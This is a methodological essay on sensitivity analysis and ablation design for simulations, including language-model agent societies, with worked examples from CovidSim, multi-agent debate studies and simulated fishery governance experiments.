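Suppose the baseline is the top left cell. Adding the veto multiplies harm by 0.50, faster decay multiplies it by 0.42, and a longer wait multiplies it by 0.46, so the three inputs look about equally important. A researcher who assumed that these effects multiply would expect faster decay and a longer wait together to reduce harm to 77.4 × 0.42 × 0.46, or about 15, but they reduce it to 1.2. Varying one input at a time from this baseline doesn't test the bottom right cell, so it can't reveal the interaction, which is the extra effect of changing both inputs together.

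The choice of baseline also changes the ranking. On a logarithmic scale, the veto has 81 per cent of the effect of the decay rate when k is 5, and 20 per cent when k is 20.

One-at-a-time variation misses more of the possible input combinations as inputs are added. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues picture these combinations as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Varying one input at a time moves along straight lines from the centre to the faces, so it never gets near a corner, and all its points fit inside a ball that touches the faces. The ball fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25% of the equivalent ten-dimensional shape when there are ten.

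### Morris screening and Sobol shares

The statistician Max Morris proposed repeating one-at-a-time steps from many random starting points. Each step gives an elementary effect,

EE = [y(input i raised by Δ) − y(before)] / Δ,

where y is the output and Δ is the size of the step. The researcher then calculates the average size of the effect for each input and how much the effect varies between starting points. With r starting points, this takes r(p + 1) runs.

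Let y be the natural logarithm of H, which turns multiplied effects into added ones, and let each step go from an input's low setting to its high one, counted as Δ = 1. The veto's effect is then −0.69 from every starting point, while the decay rate's effect is −0.86 when k is 5 and −3.44 when k is 20. This variation suggests that the decay rate interacts with another input or has a curved effect, but Morris's figures don't distinguish between these or show which other input is involved in any interaction.

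The mathematician Ilya Sobol' went further and divided the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order share of input i is

S(i) = Var(E[y | x(i)]) / Var(y).

E[y | x(i)] is the average output when input i has a given value and all the others vary. Saltelli and colleagues describe S(i) as the expected fraction by which the output's variance would fall if input i were fixed.

The small model has eight equally likely combinations of v, d and k. When an input has two equally likely settings, its contribution to the variance is the square of half the difference between the average outputs at those settings. For the decay rate, average log H differs by 2.148 between the settings, so the contribution is 1.074², or 1.154. The contributions of the other two inputs are calculated the same way, and the variance that remains after subtracting all three comes from interactions between the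 inputs.

| Source of variation in log H | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Veto (v) | 0.120 | 4% |
| Decay rate (d) | 1.154 | 42% |
| Steps (k) | 1.059 | 39% |
| Interaction of d and k | 0.415 | 15% |
| Total | 2.748 | 100% |

A second measure, the total share, is an input's own share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it. The total share is 57 per cent for the decay rate, 54 per cent for the number of steps and still 4 per cent for the veto. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the interaction counts twice.

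The shares depend on the parameter ranges and outcome measure the researcher chose, so a researcher could make the veto look trivial or important without changing the equations. If the veto could be 0 or 0.9 instead of 0 or 0.5, its share would rise from 4 to 34 per cent. If the outcome is H rather than its logarithm, the veto's first-order share is 16 per cent, interactions that involve the veto account for another 8 per cent, and the interaction between decay and steps falls below 1 per cent.

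Sobol shares also cost far more than the other methods. A standard way of estimating first-order and total shares takes N(p + 2) runs, where N is often 1,000 or more. For a model with ten inputs, typical numbers are:

| Method | Runs for ten inputs | What the runs can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five values each | 41 | The shape of each effect around one baseline |
| Morris, ten starting points | 110 | Which inputs matter, and whether their effects vary |
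| Sobol, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | Shares of variance, including interactions |

In a simulation with random draws, the researcher also has to separate the effect of an input from the effect of the random seed, usually by repeating runs with different seeds.

### Choosing a method

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017, that mentioned models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The sensitivity analysis varied one input at a time in 34 per cent of the papers and varied inputs together in 41 per cent. In the rest, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Varying one input at a time is adequate if a model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But only 7 per cent of the papers used clearly linear models, while 61 per cent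 used clearly nonlinear ones.

The abstract gives the share of inadequate papers as 42 per cent, while the conclusion gives a range of just over 20 to 65 per cent, depending on how one treats the unclear cases. Even the low figure is bad for papers that other researchers are likely to copy. The sample isn't specific to agent-based models, though, and it leaves out papers that never mention sensitivity analysis.

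For agent-based models, ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, recommend starting with an extended form of one-at-a-time variation. They compared it with Sobol shares and with a method that fits a statistical model to the output. Their test case was a simulation of roaming agents that harvest a renewable resource and reproduce. Each method provided useful but incomplete information, and they found the extended one-at-a-time curves best for uncovering the mechanisms and patterns that the model produces.

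This advice conflicts less with Saltelli and colleagues' than it seems to. A Sobol share is an average over the whole range of an input. If a simulated population survives below some harvest rate and dies out above it, the harvest rate's share will be large, but it won't show that there is a threshold or where it lies. A one-at-a-time curve with many values of the harvest rate will show both, at least near the baseline. *‘One size does not fit all’* (2020) likewise argues that the right method depends on the purpose of the model. But one-at-a-time curves are only a first step in showing that a result is robust, because a claim of robustness also covers combinations of settings that the curves leave out.

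Saltelli and colleagues remark that varying inputs together usually exposes errors in the program, because unusual combinations make faulty code crash or misbehave. Varying inputs together may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, which they suggest is one reason some modellers avoid it.

### CovidSim

CovidSim, a simulation of individuals in households, schools, workplaces and universities, helped persuade the British government to try to suppress the coronavirus in March 2020. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of the program, which has 940 input parameters, using 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios. They began with a coarse sample and added runs that varied the inputs found to matter, because computing ordinary Sobol estimates over every input would have been infeasible.

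A sensitivity analysis of CovidSim identified 19 influential parameters out of 940, but it did not test all the others. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the researchers first cut the list to 60, partly because many parameters, such as those for vaccination, played no role in the simulations. The 19 came from those 60. Three of them accounted for roughly half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the assumed effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before case isolation began, and the time between infection and becoming infectious. Interactions between parameters accounted for about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance.

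Edeling and colleagues measured how much uncertainty grew between the program's inputs and its predictions by dividing the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the scenario with stricter controls and 0.39 in the other, so relative uncertainty about tripled in the first and doubled in the second. In the stricter scenario, the average prediction was almost twice the 9,500 deaths that the program produced at its default settings, and the distribution's tail reached five or six times the original forecast.

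Even these wide distributions did not include the number of deaths Britain actually recorded. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because it started too late. Edeling and colleagues had fixed the scenario (including how many people each case infects at first and when restrictions switch on) and the structure of the model, and varied only the remaining numbers. They say that their results hold only under those conditions, and that the original forecasters had not claimed to match the deaths of the coming months.

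The most influential parameter is the fraction of contact between people that remains under social distancing. The sensitivity analysis correctly showed that predicted deaths depend heavily on this number. But as long as its range stays below 1, distancing reduces contact in every run by assumption, so a policymaker can't learn from the runs whether it actually does.

### A result that passes every sweep

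The same limit is more serious when a study compares two arms. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 random sets of coefficients for the small model, always giving the governed arm the stronger veto and at least as much decay. The governed arm wins all 10,000 times, but the researcher knew it would before the first draw, because the algebra makes its chance of losing zero. The usual statistical rule would put that chance below 0.03 per cent, but the rule applies only if each draw is a real test.

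If a model's equations fix the direction of a result, every parameter sweep will show that same direction, and the result will look more robust than almost any real discovery. Real effects tend to weaken or reverse at some settings, as the advantage of sparse networks did in Zollman's model of scientists. When a comparison comes out the same way at every setting and never weakens, readers therefore have reason to check whether the equations guarantee it.

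Sobol shares divide up the variance in the size of the governed arm's lead, but they don't show whether the other arm could have led, because they ignore the average. Adding a constant to an output leaves its variance unchanged, so a log ratio that is always negative can have exactly the same shares as one that is negative half the time.

The order of the coefficients, which the researcher never varied, decides the direction in this example. If both arms drew their vetoes and decay rates independently from the same ranges, each would win equally often. Saltelli and colleagues point out more generally that an analysis can vary only some of a model's assumptions and leaves the uncertainty in the rest unexplored. They quote a warning that if the model is wrong, calculating its sensitivity to a parameter is "a meaningless pursuit".

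### Telling robustness from construction

A researcher can test for this by removing the assumed link between treatment and outcome. In the small model, the two arms tie exactly once they have the same veto and the same decay. In a richer program, some difference may remain because the safeguard may also change how agents behave. For example, in the CMAG study of influence campaigns, the researcher would set the governed arm's dose multiplier to 1 and remove its extra decay, but keep the filter. Any remaining lead would have to come from the filter and from the agents' responses to different campaigns. If no lead remained, the two coefficients would have produced all of the original lead.

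Another test is to change the functional form, the type of equation that connects two quantities, but the change must be able to reverse the result. For example, harm might fade as 1/(1 + ck), where c is the speed of fading, instead of as (1 − d)^k. Every number in the earlier table would change, but the arm with the stronger veto and faster fading would still win every time.

A more useful change would let people react to the veto. Suppose that blocking some harmful actions provokes more attempts, so that the number of attempts rises by a fraction a:

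H = s(1 + a)(1 − v)(1 − d)^k.

With a veto of 0.30 and equal decay in both arms, the veto now reduces harm only if a, the proportional increase in effort that the veto provokes, is below about 0.43, because 1.43 × 0.70 is about 1. The original model implicitly set a to 0. Whether vetoes increase effort by 43% or more is an empirical question, and identifying it makes the simulation more useful.

The economist John Miller proposed a more aggressive approach in 1998, which he called active nonlinear tests. A program searches for settings that overturn the model's conclusion, rather than sampling settings evenly. It scores each combination of settings by how close the conclusion comes to failing, keeps the most damaging combinations, alters them and repeats the process. Miller demonstrated the method on World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, and found small changes that together had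 powerful effects.

A search can find failures that random sampling would probably miss. If a claim fails in one ten-thousandth of the possible settings, 1,000 random draws have about a 90 per cent chance of missing every failure. A search can find these failures by moving towards settings where the claim holds by a smaller margin. The researcher then has to judge whether the failing combination is plausible, because almost any model fails if given absurd values.

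A failed search is harder to interpret. If the program may change only v and d within the order that favours governance, it will fail for the same reason the sweep did. Its failure counts in favour of the claim only if the program could also change the assumptions that could reverse the result, such as the order of the coefficients or the value of a.

### Thirty runs of a language-model society

These distinctions matter for a recent study in which de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, report robustness from one-at-a-time variation. Their system, Coevolutionary Generative Societies, has 40 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network for 50 steps. At step 30, a shock turns 15 per cent of them into defectors. Each agent has a propensity to cooperate, which changes according to

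new propensity = (1 − γ) × old propensity + γ × (0.40 S + 0.35 R + 0.25 L).

Here γ is a learning rate. S moves the agent towards its neighbours' propensities if they earn more, R depends on the agent's own payoff, and L reflects advice from a language model, weighted by how much the agent trusts it.

De Curtò and de Zarzà varied six inputs over five values each, in 30 runs with a single seed. For each input, they report an index, the largest relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. They treat an index above 0.3 as meaningful sensitivity and an index below 0.1 as robustness.

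| Input | Range | Index for final cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Average initial propensity | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.222 |
| Average trust in the advice | 0.10 to 0.65 | 0.423 |
| Average learning rate | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.395 |
| Steepness of R | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.137 |
| Weight on L | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.087 |
| Steepness of imitation in S | 0.5 to 4.0 | 0.017 |

The abstract's claim that the "fixed architectural weights are robust" refers to the last two rows. Three of the other four inputs exceed the study's threshold for sensitivity. The curve for the initial propensity is a good example of what this method does well. Final cooperation falls to 0.255 when agents start out unfriendly and levels off at about 0.66 when they start out friendly. In longer follow-up runs without a shock, de Curtò and de Zarzà found that the largest jump in cooperation came between initial propensities of 0.25 and 0.40.

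The low index for the weight on L can't show that the society is insensitive to the language model, because varying that weight changes only the weaker of two routes by which the advice affects an agent. The advice shifts the agent's next action directly, and it also shifts the propensity through L. With average values for trust (0.35) and for the language model's confidence (about 0.70), the direct route moves the probability of cooperating by about a quarter of the way towards the advised action. The route through L moves the propensity by 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.70, or less than 1 per cent of the way per step.

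The simulation also multiplies trust by the weight on L, so the two may interact. The largest product in the 30 runs is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16. No run set both to their highest values, which would give 0.29.

The language model was not among the six inputs. In a separate comparison, also with one seed, final cooperation was 0.603 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.573 with Hermes 4 70B, but 0.338 with both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Without a language model, the best of three simple rules that average neighbours' propensities reached 0.495. The study reports that advice from the language model raises cooperation by 20 per cent over that rule. With DeepSeek and Qwen3, cooperation was about 32 per cent lower than under the rule, although the discussion section states that all four models exceeded it.

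The formula for R contains an assumption that survives the sweep completely. R is the propensity towards which an agent's own payoff pulls it:

R = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(payoff per neighbour − 2)]),

where α is the steepness, with a baseline of 0.8. R rises with the payoff whatever the agent did to earn it. An agent that defects against cooperators earns 5 per neighbour, which gives R = 0.92, so its success pulls it strongly towards cooperating. A cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns nothing and gets R = 0.17. This term turns the usual temptation in the prisoner's dilemma upside down.

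De Curtò and de Zarzà varied α from 0.2 to 1.8. At any positive α, a payoff of 5 gives an R above one half, and a higher payoff always gives a higher R. The sweep therefore tested how strongly success promotes cooperation, but not whether it does. Testing that would require letting R favour whichever action had earned the payoff. The society's cooperation is still not a built-in result, because its level varied widely with the starting point and the language model. But a term carrying 35 per cent of the weight favours cooperation in the situation where the game discourages it.

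The study's central claim is that agents following the full formula adapt to shocks, while agents following only the language model's advice get stuck. None of the 30 runs includes the second kind, so they don't test how sensitive that comparison is. Ten further seeds with both kinds of agent support the difference at the default settings.

### What a sweep costs with language models

One run of this society with 40 agents took 4,000 calls to the language model and about 90 minutes. At that rate, the 30 runs took 120,000 calls and 45 hours. Estimating Sobol shares for the same six inputs, with N = 1,000, would take 8,000 runs and 32 million calls, or about 500 days if the runs were done one after another. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel's *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* describes variance-based analysis as very computationally demanding even for conventional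 environmental models, and compares it with less demanding estimates from collections of decision trees.

However, researchers don't have to vary one input at a time to limit the number of runs. Six inputs, each with a low and a high setting, have 64 combinations. A standard design runs only the 32 in which an even number of inputs are high. These are enough to estimate the effect of every input and every interaction between two inputs, provided that interactions among four or more are negligible. Such a design would have taken two more runs than de Curtò and de Zarzà used, and it would have shown whether trust and the weight on L interact. It would have missed the levelling-off in the curve for initial propensity, because two settings can only give a straight line. A researcher could run the 32 combinations first and then trace full curves for the one or two inputs that matter most.

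### Varying the wording as well

Designers of these simulations also make choices that aren't numerical. A persona's layout, for example, can't be varied along a natural scale, yet it had some of the largest effects in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Some prompt wording affects how the program measures the agents' opinions rather than how the agents behave. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had language models imitate a classical model of opinion, in which agents average the views of neighbours whose opinions are close enough to their own. The classical model gives the right answer at each step, so they could measure the error directly. A final prompt turned each agent's written opinion on free markets and planned economies into a number.

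In a fully connected group of 20 Llama 2 agents, the program put an agent on the wrong side of the question in 11.8 per cent of cases when the researchers asked whether the opinion's sign was 1 and recorded −1 otherwise. Errors rose to 44.0 per cent when they asked whether the sign was 1 or −1, and to 49.3 per cent when they asked for a score from −5 to 5 in one step.

The first rewording had a much smaller effect in a sparser network, where each pair of agents had a 50 per cent chance of being connected. Errors rose only from 15.5 to 18.4 per cent, so a researcher who tested the new wording only in that network would have concluded that it hardly mattered. The contrast suggests that the effect of wording can depend on the network's design, though the reported spreads are wide and part of the difference may be chance. Llama 2 is also long outdated, and newer models may handle such prompts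 more reliably.

Multiverse analysis is a way to look for such combinations. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for data analysis, where researchers make many defensible choices about whom to exclude and how to code answers. The researcher reports the results of all reasonable combinations of these choices instead of just one. For a language-model simulation, three persona layouts, two sets of names for the actions, three formats for the history, two speaking orders and four language models would make 144 versions of the same study.

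The 144 versions are not independent pieces of evidence, because they share everything the researcher didn't vary. If the outcome measure doesn't depend on the agents' replies, as with the integrity score in the second governance study by de Curtò and colleagues, all 144 will give the same result. The researcher also needs to choose the options carefully, because a layout that no one would use in practice can make a sound result look fragile, and a list of near-identical phrasings can hide that a result is fragile.

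Running each version with 30 seeds would take 4,320 runs, which is more than most groups could do. But a researcher who planned 30 runs with one prompt can draw a new combination of wording and layout for each run without adding any runs, using the same combination in both arms of a comparison. The spread of the results then includes the effect of the wording, which 30 repetitions of a single prompt would not show. If the results split into two groups, the researcher can check which choice divides them and use any further runs to test that choice.

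## What must an ablation remove, and what must it hold fixed?

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a system and run the system again to see whether the result depends on that component. For example, an ablation might remove a fine entirely, whereas a sensitivity analysis would vary its size.

Deleting a component from a language-model simulation rarely changes only that component. A simulation might use a language model to summarise each round for every agent, then paste the summary into that agent's next prompt. Deleting the summaries shortens the prompts, halves the number of model calls and removes facts the agents cannot get elsewhere. If cooperation then falls, any of these changes may be responsible. To show that agents cooperate because they remember who cheated them, the researcher could keep the summaries but take them from a different run. The agents would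 then read as much text, from as many calls, but learn nothing about their own partners.

### Components that need each other

Imagine a fishery with two safeguards. Monitors report overfishing, and fines punish whatever the monitors report. Neither has any effect without the other, and the community survives at these rates:

| | No fines | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 20% | 20% |
| Monitors | 20% | 60% |

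A leave-one-out design removes one component at a time from the complete system. The monitors and the fines together add 40 points, but neither adds anything alone, so removing either one lowers the result by 40 points. Adding up the two losses gives 80 points, twice what the system gained. A cumulative design starts with nothing and adds components in a fixed order, so all 40 points are credited to whichever of the two is added second.

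A factorial design runs all four combinations. The interaction is 60 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 40 points, which is the entire benefit, so neither safeguard helps on its own. Leave-one-out fails in a different way when either component would be enough alone. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works, and a careless reader concludes that neither matters.

With six components, the leave-one-out and cumulative designs each need seven configurations. The full factorial needs 64, though a half-size design like the one in the previous section is often enough. *Democracy-in-Silico* ran a short cumulative sequence, so it can't show what its mediator would achieve without the fuller charter. Software frameworks such as *Shachi* can make the factorial design easier to run. *Shachi* keeps an agent's identity, memory and tools separate, so a researcher can change each one independently.

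### What to put in the gap

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) combined a factorial ablation with a placebo. A "skill" is a file of reusable instructions that the program adds before a task. Huang had a language model write four skills, then deleted their worked examples, their reference notes, both or neither. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, pass rates with these four versions and with no skill ranged only from 67.3 to 68.5 per cent.

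The full skill scored 67.5 per cent, slightly below the 68.3 per cent without a skill. The advice might still have helped if the longer prompt hurt the score. Huang therefore wrote placebo skills about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and nearly the same length (within 1 per cent). The placebos scored 66.9 per cent. The real skills' lead of 0.6 points has a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to 3.4, so there is little sign that the advice helped.

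Filler added to a prompt as a placebo can itself affect performance, as Huang recognises. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model answered 59.1 per cent of exam questions correctly without filler, 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 per cent with the same amount of blank space. A component tested against blank padding could therefore look very valuable merely because the padding did harm. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced text that fitted an agent's profile with mismatched text of nearly identical length. The agents still did worse, so shorter prompts can't explain the drop in the original ablation, but contradictory cues in the mismatched text may have hurt their performance.

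Using two different placebos is therefore safer. A study of constitutions could compare its charter with an equally long one about seating and the order of business, and with another that states the same principles for an unrelated organisation.

Sometimes the best control weakens a component instead of removing it. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether groups of language models reason better when their members have different personas. Compared with groups without personas, the most diverse groups did worse on several tests, and groups with three nearly identical personas did worse still, losing between 4.2 and 7.3 points on three of the tests. Having personas hurt performance, and making them diverse recovered part of the loss. Removing the personas entirely, without also testing near-identical ones, could not have separated these two effects.

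### The same budget without the conversation

Studies of multi-agent debate provide the best evidence on what happens when the control gets the same resources. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Many early studies compared the result with one answer from one model. But asking a model the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer also gives better results than asking it once.

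Ferreira and colleagues tested debate and voting on 23 open models. Averaged over four tests, a single answer was right 80.4 per cent of the time, a debate among three agents over three rounds 84.4 per cent, and a vote over nine independent answers 84.8 per cent. The debate also generated nine answers, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because its agents had to read one another's answers.

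Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for a fairer match. Let r be the share of tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. KT counts the answers and the other term counts the reading. For five agents, three rounds and an r of 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23, so the debate should face a vote over 23 answers. The formula also shows why the number of agents is hard to vary alone. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that each additional agent gives all the others more to read.

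The control and the debate don't always have to use exactly the same amount of resources. If the control uses no more than the debate and does at least as well, the debate has no advantage to explain. The debate has a demonstrated advantage only if it beats a control that uses at least as much.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote. Multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 points lower than votes or controls with a matched budget. In a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, single answers averaged 67.0 per cent, debates among five agents 71.5 and votes over five answers 74.7. The votes used only the answers the agents gave before debating, so the debates took more computation and scored lower. A 2026 study by Tran and Kiela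 gave both sides equal reasoning budgets. The average gap was only 0.7 points, and the multi-agent system led in a third of the comparisons.

These averages don't represent the whole literature, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits. One of the other three compared systems at roughly similar cost and found a 2-point advantage for multiple agents.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, in which each agent read messages about a different question. With Llama 3.1 8B on 250 exam questions, agents scored 56.7 per cent in the real debate and 55.0 per cent in the placebo. Most of the debate's benefit therefore did not depend on the agents reading relevant messages.

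Communication can help more when agents hold different evidence. In a second task, each of five agents saw some shared clues that favoured a wrong answer and a few private clues that favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for a vote with nearly the same token budget. But the placebo, which used irrelevant messages, scored 24.8 per cent, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. The irrelevant messages led agents to abandon the shared wrong answer, which real messages tended to confirm. A single agent with all the clues scored 92.5 per cent. Without the placebo, debate's advantage over voting would have been taken as a sign that the agents had pooled their evidence, which they mostly failed to do.

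Both studies used fairly small models, and stronger ones may pool evidence better. A comparison can also be flawed even when the budgets match. Ferreira and colleagues found that some debate transcripts had silently exceeded the models' input limit. Correcting this turned a deficit of 1.8 points for debate into a tie.

A simulated society usually has no right answer to vote on, so the control instead keeps the agents, the prompts and the number of calls the same, but gives each agent messages from a different run. If the same collective pattern appears, interaction among the agents did not produce it.

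### Letting agents write the law

GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), has a better design than most. Five agents share GovSim's lake, and each starves unless it has 7 tons of fish a round from its catch or savings. In the governed arm, agents write laws as short programs. The system tries each law on a copy of the fishery, shows voters the effects and enforces what the majority passes. Agents in the ungoverned arm can talk but can't make laws. Each arm has 40 runs, using eight models from four providers with five matched seeds per model, so every governed run has an ungoverned counterpart.

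An abundant lake can yield 50 tons a round against a need of 35. In the tight version the lake shrinks until it yields 32.5, and in the fatal version until it yields 28. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake and arm | Successful runs | Members left at the end (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant, laws | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Tight, no laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
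| Tight, laws | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Fatal, no laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Fatal, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Fatal, one agent decides | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Fatal, laws and a reserve of 100 tons | 27.5% | 1.40 |

The 22.5-point gain under abundance comes from 12 pairs in which only the governed run succeeded and three in which only the ungoverned run did. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for the study's six main comparisons raises that figure to 21 per cent, so the gain is plausible but far from certain.

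Testing several model families helps a good deal here because their results differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from zero successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Excluding Haiku, the average gain is 14 points.

The study doesn't compare its models with a simple rule, which would also be useful. Five scripted agents that always caught 7 tons each would succeed in every abundant run, because the 65 tons they left would refill the lake. GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have followed this rule. It succeeded in all ten of its abundant runs, with and without laws, and caught exactly 70 per cent of the sustainable yield, or 35 tons out of 50. Self-government therefore brought the other models closer, on average, to what the scripted agents would achieve.

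Besides having laws, agents in the governed arm reread the lake's mechanics when they draft a proposal, use more model calls to think about conservation, and see the results of test runs. A placebo legislature, in which agents draft, test and vote on laws that the program never enforces, would show how much of the gain comes from enforcement.

The advantage disappears under scarcity. In the fatal version, one governed run in 40 succeeded, because agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted three to two to expel four of the five members. The outcome measure counts expelled agents as neither starved nor lost. Only the governed arm can expel anyone, so the measure is not independent of the treatment. The two arms end with the same average number of members.

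The study calls its three variations on the fatal version ablations, although two of them add something. Extended reasoning raised the share of proposed laws that passed from 24 to 62 per cent, and the communities in all eleven of its successful runs expelled members. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. But besides supporting the institutions, the reserve made it much easier for everyone to survive, because it holds 100 tons and the shrunken lake falls short of the community's needs by at most 63 tons in total (7 tons a round for up to nine rounds). The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and in 29 of the 40 runs they failed to save the community.

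Only the dictator variation removes a part of governance, the vote. Agents had often proposed expulsions and then rejected them, so the vote looked like the obstacle. Letting one agent decide raised the success rate from 2.5 to 15 per cent, but this could be chance (p = 0.062), and four of the six successes came from a single model. The change also removed more than the vote. The number of valid proposals fell from 631 to 131, about what we would expect if only the dictator wrote laws, and the program blocked any law that expelled the dictator. According to the study, dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did. A cleaner ablation would let all five agents write laws and replace each vote with a random draw that passes the same share of laws as the votes did.

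The study's most carefully controlled experiment takes place outside the fishery. The program showed voters a law from an earlier run, with small edits that determined whether it removed a member at once or later, and the ballots differed in whether they named that member. Voters approved the law at these rates:

| | Member named | Member not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
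| Removal later | 32.6% | 55.0% |

The 32.6 per cent comes from the main experiment and the other figures from a follow-up, but together they amount to a factorial design. Naming the member lowered approval by about 6 points when the removal was immediate and by about 22 when it came later. Most of the larger effect came from self-interest, since naming lowered voters' approval of their own later removal by 38.6 points and their approval of another member's by only 5.5.

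A matched control law helped the selected member instead of removing it. Voters approved the harmful law 51.9 points less often than the control when removal was immediate and the victim was named, but only 8.3 points less often when removal was postponed and the victim was unnamed. Postponement changes more than the presentation, because a later removal may never happen. In the fishery, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws whose preview named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 whose preview named nobody. Voters who approved a postponed removal may have done so because they thought it might not happen.

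### AgentCity's staircase

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, planned a much larger experiment and published the design in April, before they had results. Their 200 agents belong to different simulated owners and produce goods from a shared pool for 200 rounds. The four configurations are cumulative:

- Baseline has no governance.
- Emergent adds norms in the prompts, deliberation, memory and a seven-stage procedure for carrying out and checking work.
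- Structural adds contracts that agents write and software enforces.
- Full adds economic incentives, simulated human judges and a second group of human principals, who supply the money.

Ruan and Zhang write that each step adds "one principal governance layer" and that this allows causal attribution. The design can show whether each step helps given the steps before it, but not whether incentives would work without contracts, or whether contracts would matter less if incentives came first. Each step also combines several mechanisms, so if Emergent outperforms Baseline, the cause may be memory alone.

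The project's main idea is that agents should govern themselves, but the Structural step introduces lawmaking by agents and enforcement by software at the same time. One hypothesis treats a win for Full over Emergent as evidence for self-government, but those two configurations also differ in enforcement, incentives and judges. An arm in which software enforces contracts written by the researchers would separate the effect of self-government from that of enforcement.

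At round 100, three disruptions happen at once. Fifteen hostile agents join, including a bloc of five that votes as one; 20 agents with high reputations disappear; and a completed project fails its quality audit. If output falls, nobody will be able to tell which disruption caused it. The disruptions may also interact, since a hostile bloc has more influence after the most reputable agents have left. It is also impossible to tell which safeguard helped a system recover, a question Ruan and Zhang leave to a later paper. Every run has the same shock at round 100, so there is no run without it to compare the second hundred rounds with.

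The plan calls for 40 runs, ten for each configuration. Another 40 runs of the Full configuration would be enough to add a condition with no shock and a condition for each disruption on its own. Ten seeds per condition may still be too few, because Ruan and Zhang calculate that the experiment has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.8 standard deviations.

### Checklists, preregistration and the audit card

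Machine-learning researchers have begun to standardise some of these controls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a seven-item card that covers, among other things, the type of baseline, the resources each side used, and whether both had the same tools and evidence. Authors mark unmeasured quantities as missing instead of estimating them, and report the designs they tried and abandoned. Reporting abandoned designs matters because the best of many can look superior by chance. In a simulation of 20 multi-agent designs, none with a real advantage, the usual comparison wrongly identified a winner 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for a method that accounted for the search across designs.

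Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results, addresses another kind of selection. Ruan and Zhang list 23 hypotheses for their main experiment, most with a threshold for failure. For example, they predict that agents without governance will complete fewer than 40 per cent of their projects, and they will accept a completion rate above 60 per cent as evidence that governance is unnecessary, so the results could count against their theory. However, they had not yet chosen the main language model, the choice that changed results most in several of the studies above.

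A researcher can also preregister a result that the design nearly guarantees. One of Ruan and Zhang's 23 hypotheses is that the system will detect at least 80 per cent of voting blocs. The program tells the bloc's five members to submit identical rankings, and the detector looks for similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang calculate that detection is nearly certain in this case, which they call the easiest to detect. They also plan to test subtler blocs, but only as an exploratory analysis.

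The Social Simulation Audit Card is the standard designed specifically for simulated societies. Ye and colleagues proposed it alongside TRAILS, their list of design and presentation choices to vary. The researcher states the claim, decides which choices are relevant to it, registers the variations and what would count as preserving the claim, reports the size of each effect, and then gives one of four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it survives the variations, *scope-limited* if it holds only under some relevant social conditions, *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on choices that should not matter, and *inconclusive* if there isn't enough evidence to decide.

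Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own experiments. They judged the claim that agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive, because of the persona layouts, and the claim that echo chambers form to be scope-limited, because of the network's initial clustering. They also varied which agents held the best-connected positions. Across these arrangements, 69 to 76 per cent of interactions stayed within a group, so they concluded that who holds these positions affects how strong an echo chamber is but not whether one exists.

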